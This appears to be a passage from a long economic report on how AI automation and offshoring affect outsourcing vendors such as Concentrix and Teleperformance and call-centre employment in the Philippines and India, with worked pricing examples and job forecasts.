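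If a client pays $20,000 a year per worker, a ten-minute contact costs it $2.78, and an AI agent that fails 15% of the time breaks even at $2.28. The lowest price given in the interviews is already well below that. Low pay therefore protects an offshore worker's job only if it lowers what the client pays, and a vendor with a large margin may have to cut its price to keep the contract.

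## Teleperformance and Concentrix, the vendors between client and worker

When a client automates its chats or moves them to a cheaper country, its outsourcing vendor usually knows well before the change appears in national employment statistics. Teleperformance, a French company now called TP, and its American rival Concentrix each employ hundreds of thousands of people and report to investors every quarter. Both lowered their revenue forecasts in 2026, partly because of automation and partly because work moved to cheaper locations. Such moves can reduce a vendor's revenue while adding offshore jobs.

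Concentrix reported revenue of $9.83 billion for the fiscal year that ended in November 2025. It has roughly 455,000 staff and about 483 sites, and a fifth of the staff work remotely, according to a company profile, *Concentrix Corp*. Operations outside the United States bring in about 89% of revenue, and the five largest clients account for about 19%.

Teleperformance had revenue of €7.42 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to ABC Bourse's *TP ajuste son objectif de chiffre d'affaires 2026* (2026). Its main division, which includes customer support, back-office work and content moderation, brought in €3.03 billion in the Americas and €3.39 billion in the rest of the world. Specialised services such as interpreting brought in the remaining €1 billion. These regional figures are a poor guide to where the jobs are, because workers in Manila may serve a client in Chicago.

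The companies' accounts are useful mainly because they are published quickly. On 29 September, Concentrix published its results for the three months to 31 August and a forecast to the end of November. Because clients can often leave at short notice, a forecast like this already reflects many decisions that have yet to affect jobs.

### Three lowered forecasts

Concentrix (2026) left its forecast for the year unchanged in March. It cut the forecast in June and again in September, and Teleperformance cut its own in November.

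| Announcement | Earlier forecast for 2026 revenue | New forecast | Growth in the new forecast | Share price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrix, 29 June | about $10.1 billion | $9.925 to $10.025 billion | +0.25% to +1.25% | −17.5% |
| Concentrix, 29 September | $9.925 to $10.025 billion | $9.83 to $9.88 billion | −0.8% to −0.3% | −12% |
| Teleperformance, 5 November | 0% to +2% growth | −2.5% to −1.5% growth | −2.5% to −1.5% | −15% |

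The growth figures exclude changes in exchange rates. Teleperformance's are like-for-like, which means they also exclude businesses it bought or sold.

StockStory's *Why Concentrix (CNXC) Stock Is Nosediving* (2026) reports that in June Concentrix cut its revenue forecast by 1.3% and its forecast for adjusted earnings per share by 6.5%. At the time, Concentrix (2026) expected third-quarter revenue of at least $2.465 billion. Rich's *Concentrix posts quarterly loss after goodwill charge* (2026) puts the actual figure at $2.45 billion, 1.2% less than a year earlier. For the fourth quarter, Concentrix expects revenue to fall 3% to 5% at constant exchange rates.

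Teleperformance's shares also fell on the September news and were down 6% at €67.16 around midday on 30 September, according to ABC Bourse's *TP est plombé par l'abaissement de perspectives de son concurrent Concentrix* (2026). They recovered to €80.80 by 5 November, when Teleperformance issued its own warning, and then fell 15%, according to the headline of BFM Bourse's *Victime expiatoire de l'IA, l'ex-Teleperformance TP livre une croissance décevante*. That returned them to roughly their late-September level.

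Teleperformance's warning was partly a late correction to its forecast. Like-for-like revenue had already fallen by 2.2% in the first quarter and 1.2% in the second, according to ABC Bourse's *Après un été délicat, TP anticipe désormais un recul de ses ventes* (2026). The company would have needed growth of about 1.7% in the second half to keep full-year revenue flat, which was the bottom of its old range. Instead, revenue fell by 1.2% again in the third quarter. If the four quarters are about the same size, the new forecast implies a fourth-quarter fall of 1.5% to 5.5%. Teleperformance, like Concentrix, is therefore preparing for a worse end to the year.

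### What reduced the revenue

Teleperformance's largest identifiable loss of revenue was in content moderation, which it calls Trust & Safety and which involves checking posts and videos for social media companies and other platforms. In the third quarter, the group's like-for-like revenue fell by about €31 million, although revenue outside moderation grew by 2.0%, or €40 to €50 million. Moderation revenue must therefore have fallen by €70 to €80 million, or about 3% of the group's revenue a year earlier. ABC Bourse's *TP (Ex Teleperformance)* (2026) links the decline to faster automation of moderation. Platforms could also have reduced this work by loosening their rules or changing vendors, and the revenue figures don't separate these causes.

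Moderation jobs are often offshore too, so their loss matters to the same economies, but it isn't evidence that AI agents are replacing customer support workers. Teleperformance's customer support revenue grew slightly in the third quarter, and faster than in the second, which is evidence against a general collapse in call-centre work.

StockStory's *CNXC Q3 Deep Dive* (2026) reports that Concentrix's managers blamed its revenue decline on faster offshoring and cuts in support by "hyperscale" clients, meaning very large technology companies. They said both problems were largely confined to a few clients and would ease in the second half of 2027. The size of the decline is compatible with this, since a one-fifth cut in spending by the five largest clients would reduce Concentrix's total revenue by almost 4%, about the middle of its fourth-quarter forecast. But the explanation leaves it unclear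 why those clients needed less support. Technology companies have the engineers to automate early, so other clients could make similar cuts later.

In the three months to May, Concentrix's revenue fell by 6% from technology and consumer electronics clients and by 14% from healthcare, but rose by 10% from retail, travel and e-commerce and by 13% from banking and insurance. Banks and online shops are heavy users of automated support, as Commonwealth Bank and Klarna show, so exposure to AI alone can't explain the pattern. Nichiforov (2026), in *Concentrix*, a profile from the research firm Analysys Mason, writes that automation is reducing telecom operators' demand for human customer care. Concentrix's revenue from communications and media clients was nevertheless flat in that quarter. It may have won work from other vendors while total demand from operators shrank.

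The effect of weak demand is harder to isolate. Teleperformance said conditions across its industry were worse than it had expected, and mentioned economic pressure on its interpreting business. Clients that sell less get fewer enquiries, and those short of money may also automate sooner, so weak demand and automation can reduce a vendor's work at the same time.

Price cuts at renewal are another possibility. Concentrix's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the work, fell from 35.1% to 33.4% in the three months to May. Lower prices could explain this, but so could higher wages or the cost of starting new contracts. In the next quarter, revenue fell by 1.2% while adjusted operating income rose by 1.3%. Widespread price cuts should have reduced both, unless Concentrix saved enough elsewhere to offset them. I think price cuts are likely in some contracts but unproven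 as a main cause of the 2026 declines.

Exchange rates had a clearer effect. They added €62 million to Teleperformance's third-quarter revenue, so reported revenue rose 1.0% even though like-for-like revenue fell. Over nine months, reported revenue fell 2.7%, more than the like-for-like decline of 1.5%. Concentrix's new forecast is slightly above last year's revenue in dollars but implies a decline at constant exchange rates. Concentrix also had $203 million of assets up for sale at the end of May. If they are sold, their revenue will leave its accounts, but the jobs may continue under a new owner.

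### The same loss of revenue with more or fewer offshore jobs

A vendor charges much more for a worker in Ohio than for one in Manila, so moving a job offshore reduces the vendor's revenue even if the amount of work stays the same. A hypothetical vendor that charges clients $20,000 a year for each of its 10,000 offshore workers and $60,000 for each of its 2,000 onshore workers has annual revenue of $320 million. Each of the three changes in the table reduces that by $20 million.

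| Change | Vendor's revenue | Offshore jobs | Onshore jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $320 million | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Clients move 500 onshore jobs offshore | $300 million | 10,500 | 1,500 |
| Clients automate the work of 1,000 offshore workers | $300 million | 9,000 | 2,000 |
| Clients get a 10% price cut on offshore work | $300 million | 10,000 | 2,000 |

An investor sees a 6% fall in revenue in all three cases, but employment in the Philippines or India rises in the first, falls in the second and doesn't immediately change in the third. In practice the changes overlap. If clients automated a fifth of those 500 jobs and moved the rest offshore, the vendor's revenue would fall by $22 million, or 7%, and offshore employment would still rise by 400.

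Both vendors attributed their weak results partly to faster offshoring, so some of their lost revenue probably corresponds to new offshore jobs, though neither said how many. Teleperformance's small growth in customer support is also more encouraging for offshore workers than it looks, because if work was moving to cheaper sites at the same time, the amount of human work may have grown faster than revenue.

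The gain is limited because an onshore job can move offshore only once, and 89% of Concentrix's revenue already comes from operations outside the United States. Some of that revenue comes from work for local customers in other rich countries, which could still move, but fewer jobs are left to relocate each year. Once relocation stops adding offshore work, automation can still reduce it.

### Who keeps the gain from automation

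Outcome-based pricing is meant to give vendors a stronger reason to automate, because the fee is the same whether a person or software resolves the case.

The hypothetical client used earlier has a million contacts a month, handled by 1,667 workers. Suppose the vendor charges $1.20 a contact, or the equivalent $720 per worker each month, and spends $600 per worker on wages, supervisors and premises. If software then settles 300,000 contacts at 25 cents each and the rest take 20% longer, the vendor needs 1,400 workers. Monthly staff costs fall by $160,000 and software adds $75,000, for a total gain of $85,000 a month.

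| Contract and owner of the software | Client's total cost | Vendor's profit | Client's gain | Vendor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $1,200,000 | $200,000 | | |
| Payment per worker, client's software | $1,083,000 | $168,000 | $117,000 | −$32,000 |
| Payment per contact a worker handles, client's software | $915,000 | $0 | $285,000 | −$200,000 |
| Payment per resolved case, vendor's software | $1,200,000 | $285,000 | $0 | $85,000 |
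| Payment per resolved case, after a 10% price cut | $1,080,000 | $165,000 | $120,000 | −$35,000 |

The gain is $85,000 in every row, and the contract affects only how the client and vendor divide it. Payment per contact is the worst for the vendor, which still handles the longer contacts but at a price based on the old average. Under outcome-based pricing, the vendor keeps the whole gain at first, but a price cut of more than about 7% at the next renewal leaves it worse off than before it automated. How long it keeps the gain depends on how easily the client can find another vendor or buy the software directly.

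The vendor also pays when the software fails. If a tenth of the contacts that the software appeared to resolve come back to a worker, the vendor needs about 60 more people, which costs $36,000 a month and removes over 40% of the gain. The client usually controls the refund rules and the systems the software needs, so the vendor can lose money because of the client's decisions. The two sides also have to agree on what counts as resolved, including how to count contacts where the customer gives up.

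There is little evidence that this pricing is common. Almost all of Concentrix's revenue in fiscal 2025 still came from charges for staffing hours or transactions, although some transaction charges could in principle cover cases that software settles. Chris Caldwell, the chief executive, said in September that clients want "measurable business outcomes", but clients who want those may still pay by the hour.

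Profits have been resilient in a difficult year, but they don't suggest that vendors are keeping large gains from automation either. Concentrix's adjusted operating income for the first nine months of fiscal 2026 was about 4% lower than a year earlier, although revenue was 2% higher. Its margin fell in the second quarter but rose in the third, which managers attributed partly to automation. Teleperformance's release, *Q3 2026 Revenue* (2026), confirms its margin target of about 14.6%.

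### Investors' pessimism and the vendors' reply

Investors have priced Concentrix as a company in serious trouble. Insider Monkey's *Concentrix (CNXC)* gives a share price of 2.68 times expected earnings. In the third quarter, Concentrix wrote down the recorded value of businesses it had bought by $1.05 billion. This was its second such write-down in a year, and it turned a profit into a net loss of $988 million.

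Both figures are weaker evidence about AI than they appear. Concentrix said the charge resulted mainly from the fall in its share price, so it largely reflects what investors already thought. The company also has about $4.1 billion of debt after subtracting cash, compared with shares worth roughly $1.5 billion before the September announcement. Lenders have first claim on its earnings, so small changes in the outlook can move the shares sharply. The 12% fall in September removed about $190 million, or 3% of the combined value of the shares and the debt. Kopernik Global Investors is among those who disagree with the market, according to Insider Monkey's *Concentrix (CNXC) Gains 13.8% as Fund Pushes Back on "AI Loser" Narrative*.

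The vendors reply that AI brings them new work. Teleperformance had about 1,400 projects involving AI at the end of September, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and over 35% of its clients used at least one of its AI products. But a project can be a large contract or a small trial, and the company has not yet made clear how much revenue the projects bring in. Its back-office work, such as processing forms, is growing quickly and is stronger evidence that vendors can find other business.

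Business from the past three years now provides half of Concentrix's revenue and is growing by 30% a year, and managers expect it to exceed $6 billion next year. But if that half grew by 30% while total revenue fell by 1.2%, the other half must have shrunk by about 20%. Some of the new business is probably the same work under new contracts. Rich describes it as business that Concentrix won and deployed in the period, while StockStory describes it as newly launched business lines. By Rich's description, a client that replaced an old call-centre contract with a new one could move its spending from the shrinking half to the growing half without adding any work.

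Investors seem too pessimistic about the next year or two, since revenue is falling by only a few percent and Teleperformance's customer support is still growing. But the vendors seem too quick to treat their losses as temporary, because the cuts by large technology clients could spread as software improves.

The vendors' reply is also about revenue, and workers can't tell from revenue whether they will keep their jobs. In the outcome-based example, automating leaves the vendor's revenue at $1.2 million a month but reduces the number of workers it needs by 267. If that pricing spreads, a vendor could report stable revenue and higher profits while its offshore employment falls.

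## The Philippines, where call centres carry the most economic weight

The Philippine IT-BPM industry, which covers call centres, back-office work and software services, employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to IBPAP, the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines. Employment is still rising, but more slowly. In July 2026 IBPAP cut its 2028 jobs target from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million, citing AI among other reasons. By 2025 the industry was already growing too slowly to reach the old target. Growth at the 2025 rate would still take it slightly past the top of the new range, so IBPAP also expects conditions to get worse.

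### Dollars, wages and the rest of the economy

The industry's revenue equals roughly 8% of the Philippines' GDP of about half a trillion dollars. Its contribution to GDP is smaller, because GDP counts only the value an industry adds within the country, and vendors also pay for foreign software and equipment. The government had expected the share to grow. The Department of Trade and Industry (DTI, 2023) gave a goal of 8.9% of GDP and $59 billion in revenue by 2028. If that share is revenue divided by GDP, the planners assumed a GDP of about $660 billion. The revenue IBPAP now expects would be 6.5% to 7.6% of that GDP.

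BusinessWorld's *IT-BPM industry still bullish on growth* describes the industry's revenue as export earnings. Vendors earn dollars but pay wages and rent in pesos, so they must sell dollars, and the country gains foreign currency to pay for imports such as fuel. How much it gains depends on what vendors spend locally. At $358 a month, the midpoint of the entry-level pay that Jabarian and Henkel report, 1.9 million workers would earn about $8.2 billion a year. The real wage bill is higher because supervisors and programmers earn more. Vendors also pay rent, electricity and taxes. Some of the remaining revenue goes to foreign owners as profit.

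In *Growth Potential and Structural Challenges in the Philippines*, Tsang (2025) traced how Philippine industries buy from and sell to each other. He found that finance and IT-BPM, the sector that includes call centres, were dominant and resilient, while manufacturing remained shallow and depended on imports. A support agent who loses a job would therefore probably struggle to find comparable work in a factory.

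### Offices, shops and provincial cities

The trade association IBPAP projected up to 3 million indirect jobs in retail, hotels, transport, construction and property when it launched its roadmap in 2022, according to Manila Bulletin (2022). It also expected 2.5 million direct jobs, which gives 1.2 indirect jobs for each direct one. If the 3 million came only from the 1.1 million new direct jobs, the ratio would be 2.7, which is hard to believe. Both ratios rely on IBPAP's figures, and the association has a reason to make the industry look important. Neither ratio accounts for what the same people would have earned and spent in other work.

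Offices are the most direct link between call centres and the wider economy. The developer SM Offices plans to add 60,000 square metres in Cebu City by the end of 2026 for corporate and outsourcing tenants, according to *BPO*, the Daily Tribune's running list of outsourcing stories. Assuming five square metres a desk, that is room for 12,000 desks, which day and night shifts can share. The developer needs tenants for decades, but the tenants' own clients can often leave at short notice, so developers and banks carry some of the risk of automation. In September 2026 both joined a coalition that IBPAP formed to attract more foreign companies, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IBPAP forms coalition to seek new investors beyond US market* (2026).

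The industry is also spreading to smaller cities. The 2022 roadmap placed 54% of the new jobs, or almost 600,000, in the "countryside", which Philippine officials use to mean places outside Metro Manila. Danao City in Cebu province got its first outsourcing site in August 2026. A month earlier, the Canadian company NQX announced 725 jobs outside the capital and an investment of 632 million pesos, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Canadian BPO firm plans P632-M expansion in PH, eyes new provincial sites* (2026). The investment comes to about 870,000 pesos a job, or three and a half years of entry-level pay, so NQX presumably doesn't expect software to take over the work soon.

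At entry-level pay, 725 workers earn roughly 180 million pesos a year and would spend much of it on local rent, food and transport. If a vendor in Manila closes a site, its workers can apply to other vendors nearby. In a city with only one vendor, they would have to move, commute or accept different work, and local shops would lose the spending from those wages in each case. Automation may therefore do more harm in provincial cities than their share of the jobs suggests.

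Many people want these jobs. Outsourcing still drew the most applications on the recruitment site Jobstreet, according to a May 2026 entry in the Daily Tribune list. In the hiring experiment at PSG, about one application in eleven led to an offer. The jobs don't require experience, but they go mainly to people who speak good English and can commute at night. Opening a provincial site removes the problem of distance for local applicants, but they still need good English.

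### One workforce, two totals

News reports give the size of the industry in 2025 as either 1.68 million or 1.9 million workers. The larger figure is IBPAP's count for the whole industry. The smaller comes from the Customer Xperience Association of the Philippines (CXAP), formerly the Contact Center Association, and covers only contact centres and business process management. IBPAP's figure already includes that segment, so adding the two would count most workers twice.

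| Millions of workers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact centres and business process management (CXAP) | 1.62 | 1.68 | 1.73 |
| Whole IT-BPM industry (IBPAP) | 1.82 | 1.90 | 1.94 |
| Difference | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

The IBPAP figure for 2024 comes from subtracting the 80,000 jobs that BusinessWorld reports for 2025. The CXAP figures come from Quiambao (2026), in *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*, who puts contact centres at about 89% of the national total. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines weaponizes GenAI to snatch market share from India's BPOs* (2026) gives 87% of the workforce and 85% of revenue for 2026. The workforce share is lower there because CXAP divided its 2026 forecast by an older industry forecast of 1.97 million workers. Dividing by IBPAP's latest forecast of 1.94 million gives 89%.

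Even the smaller total, 1.68 million business process management workers, includes some back-office staff who process forms or invoices and rarely speak to a customer. CXAP ranks India ahead of the Philippines in customer service, but customer service makes up a much larger part of the Philippine industry.

### From 2.5 million jobs to a range

The 2022 roadmap started from 1.44 million workers and aimed for 2.5 million by 2028. IBPAP (2026) replaced that target on 14 July with a range of 1.85 to 2.14 million workers and $43.3 to $50.5 billion in revenue. It said the upper end depends on training, expansion into higher-value work and cooperation with government and universities.

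If the 1.44 million was the count at the end of 2021, reaching the old target required growth of 8.2% a year. The table compares that path with what happened.

| End of year | Steady path to 2.5 million | Actual count or latest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.44 million | 1.44 million |
| 2024 | 1.82 million | 1.82 million |
| 2025 | 1.97 million | 1.90 million |
| 2026 | 2.14 million | 1.94 million |
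| 2027 | 2.31 million | 1.99 million |
| 2028 | 2.50 million | 1.85 to 2.14 million |

The industry was on course for three years and then fell behind. IBPAP's best-case headcount for 2028 now equals the earlier projection for 2026.

The workforce forecast for 2026 has fallen too. In September 2025 IBPAP expected 1.97 million workers and $42 billion in revenue, according to Manila Bulletin's *IT-BPM sector raises 2026 revenue target to $42 billion* (2025). By July 2026 it expected 1.96 million workers and $42.3 billion. The Manila newspaper 菲律宾商报's *2027年行業收入將達450億美元 IT-BPM行業靠AI實現增效不增人* (2026) reports that in September IBPAP lowered the workforce forecast again, to 1.94 million, but kept the revenue forecast. In a year, the number of new jobs expected for 2026 fell from about 70,000 to 40,000, while expected revenue rose slightly. Rounding may account for some of the fall in expected jobs,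 since each published workforce figure could be off by up to 5,000.

The forecast for 2027 is 1.99 million workers and $45 billion. If it comes true, the industry would have to lose 140,000 jobs, or 7%, in one year to match the slow case for 2028. The best case would require 7.5% growth, almost the pace of the old roadmap. Both cases therefore look unlikely unless 2027 turns out very differently from the forecast.

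IBPAP previewed the revised roadmap at a conference in late September and planned to release it in full in October, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026). The full version does not appear to have been released as of early December 2026. Celeste Ilagan was due to take over as head of IBPAP on 11 October, according to Inquirer's *IBPAP names first female CEO* (2026). The change of leadership may have delayed the release.

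### Did AI cause the cut?

In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan argues that the cut looks partly like a correction of an ambitious target. The industry had 1.9 million workers in 2025 and would have needed to grow by 9.6% a year to reach 2.5 million by 2028. Its best case now requires growth of about 4% a year, which he compares with 3.7% in 2025.

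The 3.7% appears to be the growth rate for contact centres. The whole industry grew by 4.4%, and three more years at that rate would bring it to 2.16 million workers, just above the new best case. Correcting an outdated growth rate can therefore explain a cut from 2.5 million to about 2.16 million. The middle of the new range is about 2 million, so IBPAP now expects about 160,000 fewer jobs than growth at the 2025 rate would produce. The old target wasn't obviously unrealistic when IBPAP set it, since the industry kept pace with it until 2024. Calling the cut a correction doesn't explain why growth slowed in 2025.

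Jack Madrid, IBPAP's president at the time, called the new figures more "honest" and cited rapid advances in AI, slower investment decisions and competition from South Africa, Egypt, Poland, Colombia, Costa Rica and Vietnam as causes (Zapanta, *Philippine BPOs slash growth goals on AI shift*). For the slow case, *AI, global competition force Philippines' IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (Cruz, 2026) lists policies that could discourage investors, a shortage of skilled people, poor infrastructure and the difficulty of doing business. AI isn't on that list, although Madrid said the revision as a whole took it into account.

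The size of the cuts is a better test of whether IBPAP expected AI to let fewer people do the same work. If it did, it should have lowered its jobs target by more than its revenue target. Instead, it lowered both by 14% in the best case, and by 26% and 27% in the slow one. It now expects a smaller industry in which each worker brings in about the same revenue as in the 2022 plan.

This counts against one effect of AI but not all of them. If a vendor automates and keeps its price, its revenue holds up while jobs fall. But if the client runs the software itself and sends the vendor fewer contacts, both revenue and jobs fall, as they would if the client moved to a vendor in Colombia. The revised targets don't show whether the client automated or moved.

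Madrid described the first effect in September with a hypothetical example in which 70 people might do what once took 100, while the value of the work stayed the same or rose. He called the gap between revenue growth and job growth strong evidence that AI was already making the work more valuable. The 2026 forecast was lowered for jobs but not for revenue, which is consistent with that. But a shift towards better-paid services such as healthcare administration would produce the same pattern, and IBPAP expects that shift as well.

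In *The Philippine Paradox*, Ammachchi (2026) links slower job growth to the arrival of generative AI and writes that the gap between revenue and employment growth widened again in 2025. In his figures, the gap was 1.0 percentage point in 2023, when revenue grew by 9.2% and employment by 8.2%, but 0.6 points in 2025. It rises to 1.7 points in the forecasts for 2026. If vendors had been steadily replacing workers since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the gap should probably have grown earlier.

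Madrid's next job is another reason for caution about his remarks. In July he said AI had affected some entry-level jobs, but not yet on a large scale, and that IBPAP's members had redeployed the workers. By 24 August he was leaving for Sanas, which makes AI software for speech, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IBPAP chief Jack Madrid leaves post to join speech AI firm Sanas* (2026). A trade association has an interest in reassuring investors and recruits, and a company that sells AI to call centres benefits if the technology looks helpful. His July account may still be right, but it relies on what employers told him.

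Studies of exposure can't settle the matter either, because exposure doesn't show how much of the work AI can do alone. *AI could lift productivity but pressure routine BPO work, World Bank says* (Asian Journal, 2026) reports that AI could raise productivity in Philippine companies but reduce the value of routine, rule-based outsourcing work. *Expect more job losses as AI improves* (Go, 2026) reports that Dominic Ligot, the founder of the analytics company CirroLytix, asked members of a business group how much of their job is exposed to AI, and then how much of that part AI can do "on its own".

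Most of the cut from 2.5 million probably reflects growth that had already slowed. AI probably contributed to that slowdown and to the weaker outlook, but so did rival countries and hesitant clients, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

### Losses that the totals miss

Total employment can rise even when many people lose their jobs. If vendors open 100,000 positions in a year and close 60,000, the industry reports growth of 40,000. The new jobs may be in another city or need other skills, so they may not help the people who lost theirs.

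Companies publicise openings much more readily than closures. Philippine companies rarely announce layoffs because doing so can attract regulators' attention, according to Ammachchi, who counts more than a dozen foreign outsourcing companies that expanded in the country in the year to July 2026. Concentrix announced a site in Quezon City for 4,000 workers, which fits its explanation that faster offshoring is reducing its revenue. MicroSourcing and Beepo promised 400 jobs at Clark, north of Manila, and Omega Healthcare was discussing doubling its Philippine staff to 5,000 by the end of the year.

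Call centre vendors in the Philippines can place workers on floating status, an unpaid suspension of up to six months, instead of dismissing them. Suppose a client ends its contract and the vendor has no other work for the 200 people who served it. The vendor can place all 200 on floating status. Some will move to other accounts if the vendor wins new business. Others can't wait six months without wages, so they find another job and resign. Their resignations look like ordinary turnover, although they left because the work had gone.

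A worker at the midpoint of entry-level pay loses about 123,000 pesos, or $2,150, during six months on floating status. The arrangement makes some sense when the gap between clients is short, because the worker keeps the job and the vendor avoids recruiting again. It works badly when the client has automated the work, because the vendor is less likely to find a similar account.

Floating status can also delay the appearance of job losses in employment data. If the associations include suspended workers in their headcount, a contract that ended in July might not reduce the total until January. If the associations exclude these workers, the drop appears sooner but looks the same as any other departure. Turnover also makes small losses harder to see. At an attrition rate of 30%, close to what the Philippine industry reported for 2022, more than half a million workers leave their employers each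 year.

The largest known dispute involves TTEC, an American vendor. According to Ammachchi, TTEC allegedly put at least 1,500 call-centre workers on floating status at several sites, including Novaliches in Metro Manila, Cebu and Iloilo. The case became public after dozens of former employees complained to the labour department, alleging that they lost their jobs because the American phone company Verizon had ended its contract with TTEC. TTEC has called its Philippine layoffs "need-based", according to a Daily Guardian report that Ammachchi cites.

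Neither account establishes that AI was responsible. The TTEC workers would have lost their assignments whether Verizon automated the work, hired another vendor or moved the calls to the United States. The 1,500 workers are less than 0.1% of the industry's workforce, and it would take more than 50 losses of this size in a year to offset the 80,000 jobs the industry added in 2025.

The evidence about Wipro, an Indian company, is weaker. Ammachchi reports that Wipro put about 400 employees in Cebu on floating status in late 2025 because of alleged poor performance. His source is *Ang Bayan*, the newspaper of the Communist Party of the Philippines, which is not a neutral source on a labour dispute. If the account is accurate, Wipro used floating status for reasons that had little to do with a temporary lack of work.

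Jobs that vendors never advertise are the hardest losses to see. Punongbayan points to an August 2026 Stanford study of American payrolls, in which employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell behind in occupations exposed to AI, mainly because of weaker hiring. The study is descriptive and covers another country, but Philippine call centres also rely on a steady intake of beginners.

### The workers' demands and the industry's reply

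In late November 2026, BPO Employees Solidarity (BES) threatened a national work stoppage, the "National Day to Disconnect", if the government didn't act on AI. Ayeng (2026) reports in *BPO employees to halt work if AI threats not resolved* that BES was about to hold its first general assembly in Cainta, east of Manila, and expected more than 100 workers. BES set no date for the stoppage. A group of that size can't stop an industry of 1.9 million people by itself, so for now the threat is mainly a way to get attention.

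BES pointed to TaskUs, where closed accounts and restructuring reportedly affected more than 1,000 permanent employees, nearly 3% of the company's Philippine staff based on its annual filing. BES also alleged forced redeployment, demotions, pay cuts and possible abuse of floating status. BES executive director Carlo Cleofe said technological progress must not become "an excuse for mass displacement".

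BES wants employers to consult workers, and it wants governments to guarantee fair redeployment, retraining, help finding a new job and income in the meantime. It directs these demands partly at ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, whose Digital Economy Framework Agreement promotes digital trade. BES objects that the agreement has no equally enforceable protection against AI-driven displacement, excessive workloads or surveillance by software.

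One of BES's demands, that foreign clients share legal liability when a vendor violates workers' rights, would change the economics of outsourcing. Clients can currently end or shrink a contract without paying the workers anything, as Commonwealth Bank reportedly did with its South African contractors. Shared liability would give clients a reason to ask what will happen to the workers before ending or shrinking a contract, though it wouldn't by itself require clients to pay redundancy.

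Unions also want Congress to pass a Magna Carta for BPO Workers, which they say would close the floating-status "loophole" that dates from 1974. The cost of stronger protection looks manageable, though the industry could object that it would make the Philippines more expensive than its rivals. If a vendor suspended 5% of its staff each year and had to pay them full entry-level wages for the whole six months, the cost would average about $107 a year per worker. That is a little over 1% of the $8,600 a client pays per worker each year if vendors charge twice the wage. The cost would be far higher for a small vendor that lost its only large client.

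Neither IBPAP nor CXAP appears to have answered BES directly. Both generally argue that AI changes jobs more than it removes them. CXAP acknowledges that automation has displaced some entry-level roles, but says companies are hiring prompt engineers, AI trainers and compliance specialists. Its president, Haidee Enriquez, argues that a person with AI support can settle customers' problems faster. Tim Mobley, president of the outsourcing company Connext, told Ammachchi that it had opened a fourth Philippine office this year.

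The two sides may partly be describing the same events. Madrid cited redeployment as evidence that workers hadn't suffered, while BES complains of forced redeployment, demotion and lower pay. The industry counts a support agent who moves from a bank's account to a worse-paid one as a success because the agent still has a job. Comparing pay before and after redeployment would show which side is closer to the truth, but neither association seems to publish those figures.

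Ligot, who is also a director of the Philippine AI Business Association, called the threat "significant but manageable" in Ayeng's article. Five days later, Go summarised his outlook as more job losses as AI improves. Both views can be right if the losses come slowly enough for people to find other work.

Ayeng (2026), in *Philippines Pushes Reskilling Amid AI Job Loss Threat*, reports that the presidential palace has responded by promoting reskilling programmes as a route into better-paid technology work. IBPAP lists several free programmes, including an AI academy in Cebu. Punongbayan asks what workers should train for, and proposes judging courses by whether people get jobs, keep them and earn more. He also wants employers to offer paid apprenticeships, because software may take over the simple tasks that beginners have learned from. Training helps less when the whole industry needs fewer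 people, since a better-trained applicant may then only take a job that would have gone to someone else.

### American measures against offshore support

The United States could also reduce Philippine call-centre employment through legislation or regulation. The Keep Call Centers in America bill would reward companies that keep such jobs in the country. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadband and cable companies, has also proposed measures to bring call-centre work onshore.

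Neither measure appears to have taken effect as of early December 2026. In November, Punongbayan still described them as a prospect that created uncertainty. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. FCC proposals may be the more immediate risk, because they don't expire with a Congress and the agency can adopt rules within its powers without a new law.

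Proposals can lead to job losses before they become rules. A company that plans to run a Philippine site for ten years may wait to see whether Washington will penalise it, and Punongbayan calls such a delay plausible. A delay would fit Madrid's remark in July that buyers were still investing but taking longer to decide. IBPAP's search for investors beyond the US market is a sensible precaution whether or not the bill passes.

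These delays are easy to mistake for the effects of automation, because both weaken hiring but cause few dismissals. Data by client country would help separate them. If US policy is the main cause, Philippine work for American clients should slow while work for Australian and British clients keeps growing. If the FCC proposals matter most, the slowdown should be concentrated among phone and cable companies. Automation should reduce chat work before phone work, and work on simple enquiries before difficult ones, wherever the client is based. IBPAP's published totals don't include these breakdowns.

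Employment growth had already slowed to 4.4% in 2025, when two senators introduced the bill, so American policy probably doesn't explain the whole slowdown. It could explain more of the weak forecast for 2026.

Restrictions on offshoring could also speed up automation. On the cost assumptions used earlier, an AI agent that replaces an American worker can cost about eight times as much as one that replaces a Philippine worker and still save money. A company that had to bring its calls home would therefore have a much stronger reason to automate them. Some of the jobs that left the Philippines would go to Americans, but companies would probably automate many of the simpler ones.

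## India, where support work sits beside a larger software services industry

India's technology industry earned an estimated $315 billion in the financial year to March 2026. It earns almost eight times as much as the Philippine IT-BPM industry and employs about three times as many people. Customer support is a much smaller part of the industry in India than in the Philippines, but language models also write and test code, so AI threatens much of the rest too. India's five largest IT companies employed roughly 60,000 fewer people in March 2026 than three years earlier. Most of the drop came in the first year, which was probably too early for AI to be the main cause. Other employers in the industry kept hiring.

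### Calls, software and captive centres

The revenue estimate comes from *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026), published by Nasscom, the trade association for Indian technology companies. IT services, such as writing and running clients' software, bring in $149 billion, engineering and product research $63 billion, and business process management $59 billion. Software products and hardware make up the rest. Business process management includes payroll and accounting as well as call centres, so customer support must bring in less than 19% of the total. Business process management still earns more than the whole Philippine industry.

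The industry had 5.95 million employees in the year to March 2026, 135,000 more than a year earlier, according to Shrikanth G's *Nasscom outlook* (2026). The number who answer customers is less clear. *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy*, by the Indian government's policy institute, NITI Aayog, counts 2 to 2.5 million customer service workers in 2023, more than the Philippines has in contact centres. But that count includes support staff in other sectors, many of whom presumably serve customers in India.

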